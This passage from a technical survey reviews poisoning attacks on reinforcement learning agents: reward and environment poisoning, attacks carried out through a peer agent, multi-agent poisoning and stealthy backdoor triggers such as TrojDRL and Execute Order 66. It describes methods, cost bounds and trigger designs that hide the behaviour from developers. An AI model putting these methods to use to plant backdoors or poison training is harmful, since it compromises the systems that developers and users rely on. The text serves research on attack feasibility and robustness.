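$$Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s),$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\qquad \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2\le\sqrt d.$$

The first two constraints apply at every step to the states that the target policy can visit at that step. The second keeps the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker alters no rewards while the victim follows the target policy. The problem is convex, and the task is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*>0$.

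The features restrict the attacker in a way that a table does not. Suppose an unwanted action's features are halfway between those of two target actions at the same step. Its reward must then be halfway between theirs. The attacker has to leave both target actions unchanged, so it cannot change the unwanted action's reward either, however large its budget for changing unwanted actions.

If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker gives rewards according to the poisoned weights $\theta^\dagger$ whenever the victim departs from the target. Each departure adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to the victim's regret, so the number of departures is at most that regret divided by $\epsilon^*$, by the same reasoning as in Rangi and colleagues. The same $\theta^\dagger$ works on every learner with sublinear regret.

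A proof by contradiction shows that when $\epsilon^*$ is negative, no attack can succeed with total tampering that grows more slowly than $T$. Suppose such an attack succeeded against LSVI-UCB, a learner that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. The victim would visit every state on the target's route a number of times proportional to $T$, so the tampering's average effect on the estimates for the route would shrink to zero. The victim would therefore learn the true values along the route and still choose the target, so it must rate the alternatives no higher. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use the victim's estimates to construct weights that satisfy all the constraints with a margin of at least 0. This contradicts the assumption that $\epsilon^*$, the largest possible margin, is negative. A separate argument excludes $\epsilon^*=0$, since a successful attack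 requires a strictly positive margin.

A positive result under the theorem covers all learners with sublinear regret, while a negative one guarantees only that a modified version of LSVI-UCB resists. The modified version uses a regularisation term that grows with the number of episodes, where the original uses a constant. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that it still has sublinear regret.

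For the two-state example, they report $\epsilon^*=-0.1$, the same shortfall as before. This figure holds only if the poisoned rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The limit on the size of $\theta_h^\dagger$ alone would allow a negative reward for switching, which would make the target attackable.

$\epsilon^*$ also depends on the start state. If every episode starts in state 1, the target policy never visits state 2, so under the test the attacker may lower the reward for staying there from 0.6 to 0. Leaving state 1 is then worth nothing, and $\epsilon^*$ rises to 0.25. The attacker has to alter this reward only on the rare occasions when the victim goes to state 2. Rangi and colleagues would not allow the change, because they protect target actions even in states the target policy never visits. If some episodes start in state 2, a victim that follows the target policy collects the 0.6 there,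 and lowering it would mean altering the reward in each of those episodes.

### Predictions for simulated control tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried the test outside small tabular environments, using CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to describe an environment as a linear MDP. Different runs of CTRL on the same environment give different descriptions, and the test classifies some of them as attackable and others as robust. The researchers collected 100 of each and attacked victim agents for up to 20,000 episodes. The target behaviors were those described earlier, such as a two-legged robot running backwards.

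To judge each attack, they fitted a straight line to the cumulative cost over the first 500 time steps and counted the growth as sublinear if the cost was lower than the line overall. They also checked the victim's behaviour, for example whether the robot's average speed was negative.

| Task | Classified as attackable: sublinear cost | Classified as attackable: target behaviour | Classified as robust: cost not sublinear | Classified as robust: no target behaviour |
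|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but they apply to CTRL's descriptions of the environments, not the environments themselves. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that their guarantees may not hold for the original environment. The same robot appears in both groups, so the results don't settle whether it is safe from this attack. The cost measure is also lenient, because a cost whose growth slows early and then becomes linear would count as sublinear. In 12% of the cases classified as robust, the car still showed the target behaviour. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only low-cost attacks on one learner.

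Attack cost is higher when the attacker doesn't know the linear MDP. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage attack that first steers the victim towards the target while estimating what it needs, then switches to fixed penalties on other actions. Its cost grows as $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for an attack whose cost grows as $\sqrt T$. The guarantee depends on many conditions, including a particular kind of learner. Even if this method finds no attack, another method might.

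### Acting only through another agent

The attacker in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* controls only a second agent, the peer. The paper studies this case because an agent's rewards are often internal or specific to its goal, so an attacker can't alter them. The victim learns the best response to the peer's behaviour, and the attack cost measures how far the peer departs from its usual policy.

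A one-step game shows how limited this attacker can be. The peer chooses $a$ or $b$, and the victim chooses $a$, $b$ or to do nothing. The victim earns 1 if it matches the peer, $r$ if it does nothing and 0 otherwise. The peer normally plays $a$, so the victim does too. Suppose the attacker wants doing nothing to earn the victim at least $\epsilon$ more than either other action. If the peer plays $a$ with probability $q$, the victim's expected earnings are $q$ from $a$ and $1-q$ from $b$. The larger of these is never below 0.5, so the attack is possible only if $r\ge 0.5+\epsilon$.

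With $r=0.8$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, any $q$ between 0.3 and 0.7 works, and 0.7 is the closest to the peer's usual behaviour. With $r=0.4$, no $q$ works. An attacker who could change the rewards would raise $r$ to $1+\epsilon$.

In larger environments, even finding out whether an attack exists is hard. The number of alternative policies is not the main difficulty. In environments where the victim keeps returning to every state, it is again enough to compare the target with policies that differ from it in one state, as in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues. But the peer's policy affects the victim's score twice, through the rewards in each state and through the share of time the victim spends there:

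$$\rho_2=\sum_{s,a_1,a_2}\mu^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s)\,\pi_1(s,a_1)\,\pi_2(s,a_2)\,R_2(s,a_1,a_2).$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the peer's policy and $\pi_2$ is the victim's. Since $\mu$ also depends on $\pi_1$, the constraints contain products of unknowns, as they do when an attacker changes the dynamics.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that deciding whether any peer policy achieves the attacker's goal is NP-hard. The proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula, into an attack problem. A fast method for deciding whether any given attack is feasible would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The result covers the worst case, so many individual attacks may still be easy to plan.

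The paper also proves a sufficient condition for feasibility and gives upper and lower bounds on the cost of the best attack. In the one-step game, $r\ge0.5+\epsilon$ is necessary and sufficient for feasibility. In general, one working peer policy is enough to prove that the attack is feasible. Checking a candidate policy is much easier than finding one, because the victim faces an ordinary MDP once the peer's behaviour is fixed. One of the paper's two algorithms searches for a working policy while trying to keep the cost low, but the attack may still be possible if the search fails.

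### A loss that the victim cannot avoid

These results concern attackers who want the victim to learn a particular policy. An attacker that only wants to do damage can sometimes guarantee a loss whatever the victim does. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the attacker hides the true dynamics $X$, which are drawn from a finite list with known probabilities. The attacker then draws false dynamics $Y$, with probabilities that may depend on $X$. The victim trains entirely in $Y$ but afterward has to act in $X$.

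In one of the paper's examples, a defender has a powerful air defence system with probability one half. An opponent sends drones to find out whether it does. The defender tosses a coin to decide whether to show a working system, and borrows one if necessary. The opponent is then equally likely to see a working system whether or not the defender owns one, so it learns nothing.

The attacker chooses the probabilities to minimise the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much $Y$ reveals about $X$, subject to a limit on the average cost of the deception. The victim knows these probabilities and picks the policy with the lowest expected regret. Suppose that each possible $X$ has its own optimal policy, and that any other policy loses more than $\epsilon$ in at least one state. The expected regret $R$ then satisfies

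$$R\ \ge\ \epsilon P_e,\qquad H(P_e)+P_e\log|\Omega|\ \ge\ H(X)-I(X;Y),$$

where $P_e$ is the probability that the best possible guess about $X$ is wrong, $|\Omega|$ is the number of possible dynamics and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The second formula is Fano's inequality. With two equally likely dynamics and no information, the best guess is wrong half the time, so the regret is at least $\epsilon/2$.

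"Invincible" therefore means that no training method can reduce the expected regret below this bound, even if the victim knows the attacker's strategy. The bound holds on average over many draws of $X$, so a victim may still guess correctly in any one of them. It vanishes if the victim already knows the dynamics, because then $H(X)=0$. The proofs assume a victim that plans with a model of the environment, although the paper also tests the attack on Q-learning.

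In an example with three states and two equally likely dynamics, the attack caused a regret of 3.84, about 44% of the value the victim would otherwise have achieved. The paper attributes the attack's strength to randomness because a victim can reverse a deterministic change. But a victim can do so only if different true dynamics produce different false ones. In the example, the attack cost is 1.5 for disguising the first dynamics as the second and 2 for the reverse. Always showing the second is deterministic, yet it hides which dynamics are true. Its average cost is 0.75, compared with 0.875 for choosing which dynamics to show by coin toss.

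After training, the victim also has to stick to a policy that prescribes one action per state. Suppose the six-cell grid has a wall between cells 2 and 3 with probability 0.5, and training reveals nothing about it. Under such a policy, an agent in cell 2 that must reach cell 3 does best to go down, which loses 0.38 if there is no wall and nothing if there is one, or 0.19 on average. An agent with memory could move right and take the detour only if it hit a wall, which loses 0.162 if there is a wall and nothing otherwise, or 0.081 on average. In the three-state example, the victim could identify which dynamics it was in from a single genuine step.

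The attack hides the dynamics, so it can affect every goal in a shared environment, though some goals may be unaffected. For example, an agent heading for cell 4 can follow a policy that is optimal with or without the wall, so hiding the wall doesn't worsen its performance.

### Feasibility in larger families

None of these papers tests a family of tasks, but the definitions imply a limit on attacking one. Adding a task to a family cannot enlarge the set of manipulations that work on every task, so if even one task cannot be attacked, no manipulation works on the whole family.

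Suppose two victims play the one-step game with the same peer. Doing nothing earns one of them 0.8 and the other 0.55. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker can influence the first by randomising the peer's actions, but nothing the peer does will influence the second. Similarly, if the penalty in the door example could not exceed 10, the attacker could keep the agents in tasks A, B and C away from the door, but not the agent in task D.

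A family of tasks can also resist poisoning even when each task can be attacked alone. In the two-state example with bounded rewards, suppose one task always starts in state 1 and the other always starts in state 2. Each is attackable by the test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues. The attacker must lower the second-step reward for staying in state 2 below 0.5 for the first task, but for the second must either leave it at 0.6 or alter rewards in every episode. No single table of rewards does both, so an attack on the pair that avoids altering rewards in every episode would have to give the two agents different rewards.

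With more access to the victims, an attacker could again target the whole family of tasks. The combined attack of Rangi and colleagues follows the same rule whatever the task, so an attacker who intercepts every agent's actions and rewards could use it to force one target policy on all of them. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever a victim departs from the target policy, so the attack requires every target action in every task to have a positive expected reward. The task with the smallest such reward has the highest cost bound. Many tasks give no reward until the agent reaches its goal, and in these a target action that earns 0 would look no better to the victim than a departure.

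## One manipulation for a group of learners, from 2023

In *Poisoning the Well*, Bector and colleagues change a shared environment to steer every agent that trains in it, an attack they call collective environment poisoning. They believe it is the first environment poisoning attack on several learners at once. It keeps the two-level design of TEPA, in which one learner alters the terrain while another trains on it, but targets a population instead of a single victim.

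### Three kinds of population

In an "implicit collective", each agent trains in its own copy of the environment and learns only from its own experience. All the copies follow one blueprint, which the attacker changes. The agents affect each other only indirectly. If one is slow to adopt the target behaviour, the attacker adjusts the next change in response, and all the others have to train with it too. Bector and colleagues suggest the example of a single-player computer game whose engine steers all its players towards some behaviour, with each new release being one step of the attack.

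In the other two kinds of population, the agents share one copy of the environment and observe each other's positions. A single neural network learns from all the agents' experience and controls them all. In a "swarm collective", the agents are anonymous, so the network learns one behaviour for all of them. In a "true collective", the network also receives a label for the agent it is controlling, and each agent has its own random seed, so agents can behave differently.

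The implicit collective is the most informative of the three about how widely one manipulation can affect different learners, because its members learn separately, whereas a swarm of 20 agents is closer to one learner with 20 bodies.

### Describing a population of any size

The attacker needs to know how the victims are behaving to choose its next change. TEPA and DBB-EPA relied on the victim's latest trajectory. But the victims here update their policies after every step, so one trajectory mixes several policies. It also leaves out states that the victim often visits but happened to miss that time. Storing more trajectories would cover more states, but the attacker could not tell whether two different actions in the same state came from an old policy and a new one or from a single policy that acts partly at random.

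For each victim, the attacker therefore records the last action the victim took in each state, or "no action" if the victim has never been there. The "no action" entries are also useful, because they show which parts of the terrain don't matter to that victim.

This record grows with the number of states, so the attacker compresses it with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns the record of victim $k$ into a probability distribution $\phi_k$ over a short list of numbers. The decoder $q$ takes a sample $z$ from that distribution, together with a state $s_n$, and predicts the recorded action $a_n$. Training maximises

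$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\phi_k}\big[\log q(a_n\mid z,s_n)\big]-D\big(\phi_k\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps each $\phi_k$ close to a standard normal distribution, which makes the distributions of different victims easier to combine.

A population of $K$ victims produces $K$ distributions, which the attacker replaces with a single one, their Wasserstein barycentre:

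$$\phi=\arg\min_{\phi'}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K W^2(\phi_k,\phi').$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance. For bell curves in one dimension, $W^2$ is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, so the barycentre is the bell curve whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the individual curves' values. The barycentre has the same format whether there are two victims or 200, so the attacker can train its strategy on a population of one size and use it on another.

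Averaging also loses information. Suppose two victims have distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their barycentre is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two victims both centred at 0 with that standard deviation would have the same barycentre, so the attacker cannot tell a divided population from a united one. Bector and colleagues acknowledge that a single barycentre ignores subgroups, but they presume that the poisoning works well enough for this not to matter. That is plausible for agents that differ only by chance, but agents with different goals would form lasting subgroups, because more training would bring each closer to its own best route.

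### Results on the grid

The experiments use the same kind of terrain as TEPA's, with the same loss of 1 point per step. The attacker can raise or lower every cell by up to 1 at each step, for 15 steps, and wants the agents to follow a path that is not optimal on the original terrain. The victims use Q-learning in the implicit collective and DQN in the other two.

Bector and colleagues report three measures. Accuracy is the share of target states in which the victims' most probable action is the target action, and soft accuracy is the average probability of the target action. Effort is the average change in a cell's height since the previous step, so it can fall to zero even when the terrain differs greatly from the original.

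For comparison, they extended TEPA to populations by compressing each victim's trajectory and joining the results end to end. This keeps everything the attacker knows about each victim, but the joined description gets longer with each added victim, so the strategy only works for one population size.

Against a single victim, the extended TEPA reached an accuracy of 1.0 within three changes. With two or three victims its accuracy fell and varied more, especially when the victims had different random seeds. The barycentre attack did better against two or three victims than against one. Its first changes were also about half as large, with an effort of 0.4 to 0.6 compared with 0.8 to 1.0 for the extended TEPA. Bector and colleagues suggest that full information about several victims confuses the attacker. But one attack also records trajectories while the other records last actions, so the comparison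 doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the barycentre.

| Population | Sizes attacked | Final accuracy of the barycentre attack | Strategy trained on 3 agents, tested on 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 1 to 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 at both sizes |
| Swarm | Up to 5 | Above 0.9 | Falls as the population grows |
| True | Up to 20 | Roughly above 0.8 | Falls more than in the swarm |

The strategy lost less accuracy when moved to a different population size if it had been trained on larger populations. In true collectives of 10 or 20 agents, effort was still 0.3 to 0.4 at the last step, so the attacker had not settled on a final terrain. An accuracy of 0.8 for 20 agents could mean either that all of them depart from the target in a fifth of its states or that four of them ignore it completely.

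In the transfer test on implicit collectives, soft accuracy ended at about 0.5. The target action was always the most probable one, but its average probability was only about one half. An agent that always takes its most probable action would follow the whole path, but one that chose at random, with a probability of 0.5 for each target action, would take six of them in a row only 1.6% of the time.

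Only the attacks on swarm and true collectives were "ultra-blackbox"; for implicit collectives, the attacker's reward during training came from the actual policies of proxy victims. Five of the eight criteria for comparing attack strategies came from an external system rather than the attacker's own estimates, so a real attacker might have to choose a strategy with less information.

### What differed between the victims

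Bector and colleagues tested each strategy on 20 populations. For implicit collectives, ten populations used the random seed from the attacker's training, and in the other ten every agent had a different seed. For the other two kinds, ten populations started with network weights from the range used in training, and ten started with weights from another range.

The start and the goal did not vary. The framework refers to each agent's "individual task", but the formal model has one reward function and one start distribution for the whole population, and the task in the experiments is to find the shortest path from the start cell to the goal cell. The paper leaves attacks on "heterogeneous" populations to future work. Bector's thesis gives one reason to study populations, which is that industrial systems contain many agents learning the same or different tasks at once, but the 2023 experiments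 cover only agents with the same task.

The results are therefore evidence that the manipulation works across populations of different sizes and across learners that differ only in their seeds or initial weights.

### Different goals on the same terrain

There is no known published experiment in which researchers poison an environment once and then test it on learners with different goals or start states. The six-cell grid shows that such an attack is possible in principle. Suppose again that each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, and that the attacker wants agents in cell 1 to move down. Raising cell 2, so that all moves into it often fail, diverts an agent heading for cell 3 but not one heading for cell 2. Suppose the attacker instead interferes only with the move from cell 1 to cell 2, so that it succeeds with probability $p$.

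| Goal | Expected steps if the agent first moves right | Steps if it first moves down |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | $1/p$ | 3 |
| Cell 3 | $1/p+1$ | 4 |
| Cell 4 | $1/p+2$ | 1 |
| Cell 5 | $1/p+1$ | 2 |
| Cell 6 | $1/p+2$ | 3 |

If $p$ is below 1/3, all five agents move down from cell 1, wherever they started. One change to the dynamics therefore enforces the attacker's choice for every goal and start state in the family.

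Training an attacker only on agents heading for cell 3 wouldn't favor this change, because raising cell 2 works just as well on them. To learn it, the attacker would need to train on agents with several different goals. The terrain might also interfere with the change. If cell 2 is much higher than cell 1 but level with cell 5, the lower route has to make the same climb in smaller steps. Giving the agents in an implicit collective different goal cells would be a simple way to test this.

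Research on meta-learning comes closest to such a test. A meta-learner trains on many tasks to find a policy it can adapt to each with very little further training. In *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the attacker rescales the reward signals during this training, misleading the learner about its progress. In experiments that included a navigation task and a simulated running robot, the resulting policies adapted significantly worse. However, this attack aims to damage one learner's performance, so it does not show whether an attacker could plant a chosen behaviour in several tasks at once. A later multi-task study, *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), examines poisoning at test time.

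### One dataset for agents with different rewards

Research on Markov games includes agents with different goals. In these games, several agents act at once, and their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022; published at AAAI in 2023) describes an attack that poisons one stored dataset from which all the agents learn. Each record contains the state, the joint action and one reward per agent, and the attacker can change any of the rewards.

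The attacker wants each agent's target action to be dominant, which means that it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. For agent $i$, with $a_{-i}$ standing for the actions of all the others, the condition is

$$Q_i\big(s,(\pi_i^\dagger(s),a_{-i})\big)\ \ge\ Q_i\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big)+\iota$$

in every state, for every $a_{-i}$ and every $a_i\neq\pi_i^\dagger(s)$. The margin $\iota$ plays the same role as $\varepsilon$ in the attack of Ma and colleagues. An agent doesn't need to know anyone else's rewards to see that its target action is dominant.

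Wu and colleagues use a small game to show why attacking each agent separately can require more manipulation. The first number in each cell is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1 takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both agents to take action 1. The reward for action 1 is always 1 higher than the reward for action 2. Action 1 is therefore already dominant for both agents, and the attacker doesn't need to change any data.

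Now suppose the attacker treats each agent as a lone learner that ignores the other's actions. If the dataset contains 10 records of each joint action in which the agents match and 90 of each in which they don't, action 1 earns each agent 1.2 on average and action 2 earns 1.8. To reverse this ranking, the attacker must change each agent's rewards by a total of more than 60, or more than 120 for both agents.

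The saving depends on what the agents observe. Wu and colleagues assume that each agent sees the joint action but only its own reward. The saving also requires that the agents affect each other's rewards. In an implicit collective they don't, so attacking them jointly would save nothing in this way.

Although there is one dataset, the attacker alters each agent's rewards separately rather than finding one change that works for several goals, such as the unreliable move in the six-cell grid. The attack does apply across start states, because the condition on the target action covers every state at every step of an episode.

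It also covers a broad class of learners. The attacker assumes only that agents will play dominant actions if these exist, and that each agent's policy is a solution to some game that is plausible given the data. Careful learners allow for errors in their estimates, so the attacker works backwards from the last step and makes the lowest plausible value of the target action exceed the highest plausible value of every alternative by $\iota$. If some combination of state and joint action never appears in the data, the attack is impossible against some learners. If every combination appears, a sufficient condition for success is

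$$\iota\ \le\ 2b-(H+1)\,\rho,$$

where rewards lie between $-b$ and $b$, an episode has $H$ steps and $\rho$ is the largest uncertainty about any average reward. With $b=1$, $H=9$ and $\iota=0.1$, the attacker can be sure of success if no average reward is uncertain by more than 0.19.

When the attack's size is the sum of absolute changes to the rewards, linear programming finds the cheapest one. That can still be very expensive for large groups. Wu and colleagues construct a dataset in which the original rewards are the opposite of what the attacker needs. If each agent has $A$ actions and every combination of state and joint action appears at least $N$ times at each step, the attack on $n$ agents costs at least

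$$N\,H\,|S|\,n\,A^{n-1}\,(2b+2\rho+\iota).$$

The factor $A^{n-1}$ counts the combinations of actions that the other agents might take, since the target action has to be best against all of them. With two actions each, an agent in a pair faces two combinations and an agent in a group of ten faces 512. The attack requires this dominance because it assumes so little about how the agents learn. An attacker who knew more about them might not need dominance, and could then leave many of these rewards unchanged.

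### Groups that learn online

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker who, as in Rangi and colleagues' work, can replace actions and change rewards during learning. Liu and Lai count an attack as efficient and successful if the total tampering and the number of departures from the target both grow more slowly than training time. As in the single-agent case, tampering with only actions or only bounded rewards is not always enough.

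In one example game, two agents each earn 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if neither does. The attacker wants both to defect. If it can only replace actions, it cannot push the reward for cooperating below 0.1, the lowest reward in the game. It would have to raise the reward for mutual defection instead, by replacing actions even when both agents defect, and the number of replaced actions would then grow in proportion to time.

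A second game shows the limit for rewards that must stay between 0 and 1. Mutual defection in the first step gives a reward of 0.2 and leads 90% of the time to a state where defecting again gives 0.1. Any other choice leads 90% of the time to a state where defecting gives 0.9. In both cases, the remaining 10% leads to the other state. If the attacker lowers the first-step reward for every other choice to 0 but leaves the target rewards alone, mutual defection is worth $0.2+0.18=0.38$ and the alternatives are worth 0.82.

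Replacing the agents' actions can work if every state has some joint action that is worse than the target for all of them. In a two-agent game, the attacker leaves the actions unchanged if both agents obey. If only one obeys, the attacker carries out the target joint action 75% of the time and the bad one 25% of the time, and if neither does, the split is 50–50. Obeying therefore always improves an agent's chances of the better outcome. But this method fails if the agents' interests are directly opposed, because whatever is worse for one is better for the other.

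Tampering with both actions and rewards avoids that difficulty. Liu and Lai extend the combined attack of Rangi and colleagues to groups by applying it to each agent that departs from its target. If every agent's regret is at most $\mathcal R(T)$, the expected cost for $m$ agents is at most

$$\frac{2m\,\mathcal R(T)}{R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the smallest expected reward that any agent receives for following the target. For a given regret bound, this grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas the worst case for a stored dataset grows exponentially. Two things help the online attacker here. It controls the actions as well as the rewards, and it pays only when an agent actually departs from the target.

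Like the single-agent version, the attack works whatever the agents' goals are, as long as $R_{\min}$ is positive. Each episode may also begin in a different state.

An attacker that doesn't know which joint policy would serve it best can first override all the agents' actions for a while to explore the environment, then enforce the best policy it has found. Against V-learning, an algorithm in which the agents learn without central coordination, if the attacker explores for $K^{2/3}$ of $K$ episodes, the attack cost grows no faster than $K^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 million episodes, the attacker would explore for about 46,000.

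Liu and Lai simulated this with three robots that collect empty cans and manage their batteries. The attacker wanted either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the rewards of the other two. Over 10 million episodes, the attacker that had to explore did nearly as well as one that knew the best policy from the start. In the second defection game, where neither simpler method can work, only the combined attack kept its cost from growing in proportion to time.

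### Corrupting the feedback of one agent

When agents interact, an attacker may not need access to all of them. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that corrupts the payoffs one agent observes and lets the others adjust to that agent's behaviour. The paper studies strongly monotone games, where each agent chooses from a continuous range of actions and there is exactly one Nash equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its action alone. These games have no states and no sequence of decisions, so they are much simpler than most reinforcement learning tasks.

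If agent $k$ chooses $x_k$ and the others choose $x_{-k}$, the attacker replaces its payoff $u_k$ with

$$\tilde u_k(x_k,x_{-k})=u_k(x_k+\delta,\,x_{-k})+\Delta(x_{-k}).$$

The shift $\delta$ moves the agent's best response by the same amount in the opposite direction. The attacker chooses $\Delta$ so that the false payoff equals the true one at the new best response. As the agents approach the new equilibrium, the attacker has less and less to change, and its total tampering grows more slowly than training time.

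One of the games is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With the payoffs in Yao and colleagues' experiments, ten firms each produce 16.4 units in equilibrium. If the attacker sets $\delta=5$ for one firm, that firm's output falls to 7.3 units, and each of the other nine, whose feedback is unaltered, raises its output to 17.3.

The attack affects the other firms less in larger groups. In simulations with 10, 50 and 100 firms and a shift of 10, it moved the equilibrium less as the number of firms increased. The attacker also has limited control over where the equilibrium goes. It needs to know the victim's full payoff function. To choose even the approximate direction of the shift, it must also know how every agent's payoff depends on the other agents' actions.

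Agents that learn faster are easier to attack. If their average squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks as $t^{-2\alpha}$ after $t$ rounds, the attack cost over $T$ rounds is at most on the order of $T^{1-2\alpha/3}$. Ignoring constants, this bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 for the fastest algorithm, with $\alpha=0.25$, and about 630,000 for one with $\alpha=0.05$. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

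This kind of reach does extend to agents with different payoffs, but it depends entirely on their interaction.

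## Triggers that work across environments and algorithms

An attack that changes a victim's behaviour everywhere conflicts with the victim's task. In the door example, the agent in task D had no other route, so it could obey the rule only by giving up its goal. A backdoor avoids most of this conflict. If the agents avoid the door only when a certain light is on, D's agent reaches its goal in every ordinary episode and its developers see nothing unusual.

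Rathbun and colleagues, whose SleeperNets attack appears below, write the attacker's two aims as

$$\max\ \mathbb E_{s}\big[\pi^+(a^+\mid\delta(s))\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\ \mathbb E_{s}\big[\,|V^{\pi^+}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)|\,\big].$$

Here $\delta(s)$ is state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ is the target action, $\pi^+$ is the poisoned policy, and $\pi$ is the policy the victim would have learned without the attack. Researchers measure the first aim by the attack success rate, which is the average probability of the target action when the trigger is present. They measure the second aim by the agent's return when the trigger is absent.

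In the six-cell grid, adding a light that can be on or off turns six states into twelve. The attacker's rule covers the six states where the light is on and leaves the agent free in the other six, so agents with different goals can follow the same rule and still complete their tasks.

### Fixed rewards and a patch of pixels

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents. The agents played Atari games, and the trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of the screen. The agents learned with an actor-critic algorithm, which makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$.

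The attacker sets the reward in a poisoned state to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. If every action earned a high reward in these states, $V(s)$ would rise too, and the target action would gain no advantage. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also replaces the victim's actions, so that the victim takes the target action in half of the poisoned states and another action in the rest. In the weaker version, the attacker changes only observations and rewards.

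Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was on screen. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, agents with a planted target action lost a life after about 25 states with the trigger, compared with 723 for a normal agent. Without the trigger, they lasted about as long as a normal agent.

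Kiourti and colleagues tested their attack against the same learning algorithm in six games, with a separate poisoned model for each game. No backdoor had to work for more than one goal.

### Triggers that occur naturally

In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) used triggers that the environment can produce on its own, unlike a patch of odd pixels, which the game would never show. They expect these triggers to be harder to detect. The training environment generates the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to intercept the agent's observations.

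One approach treats the backdoor as a second task. The agent trains in several copies of the environment in parallel, some with the normal reward and some with the trigger and the attacker's reward. This often worked well when 10% to 20% of the data contained the trigger. The two tasks have the same actions but reward different behavior, much like two members of a task family, and the agent uses the trigger to identify which task it is in.

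In the LavaWorld grid, the agent has to reach a green square without stepping into a river of lava. Three extra lava squares lie elsewhere on the grid. The trigger is a cross or a T formed by these squares and the river. When it appears, the agent earns a reward only for walking into that pattern. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

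Ashcraft and Karra also added artificial triggers to a boxing game and reversed the sign of the reward whenever the trigger was present. The agents scored 52 on average in normal play and −60 or −66 with the trigger, depending on whether they saw the screen or the game's memory. In a third environment, where four pursuers have to surround an evader, the researchers retrained one pursuer with a reward for coming within one step of completing the circle and a penalty for completing it. Its average reward levelled off at around 250, which indicates that it often stopped just short.

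A natural trigger can appear by accident, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. A developer who tests the LavaWorld agent on enough layouts will eventually see it walk into the lava.

Ashcraft and Karra use "multi-task" to mean one ordinary task plus the attacker's task. Each environment had one ordinary goal, and they trained a new agent for each trigger.

### One chosen state

*Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) used a single state as the trigger. The agent plays normally until it reaches one particular screen, which it never saw in training, and then takes the action the attacker chose.

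The attacker changes neither rewards nor actions. It alters the pixels of some training images by amounts that are very hard to notice, using a technique called gradient alignment. A neural network learns by moving its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that reduces its training loss, $L_{\text{train}}$. The attacker has a loss of its own, $L_{\text{adv}}$, which is low when the agent takes the chosen action in the chosen state. It adjusts the images to minimise

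$$1-\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|},$$

which is zero when both losses fall fastest in the same direction. Each ordinary training step then also moves the agent towards the attacker's goal.

In Breakout, changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 was enough to induce any of the four actions without reducing overall performance. Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions, was harder. In the chosen state, clean agents took the combined action of moving up and right and firing 72% of the time. By poisoning a quarter of the training data with colour changes of up to 8, the attacker could make agents in that state go left 93% of the time or down 66% of the time. But these agents scored about 950 and 860 on average, compared with 1,700 for clean ones, so their developers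 might well have noticed a problem.

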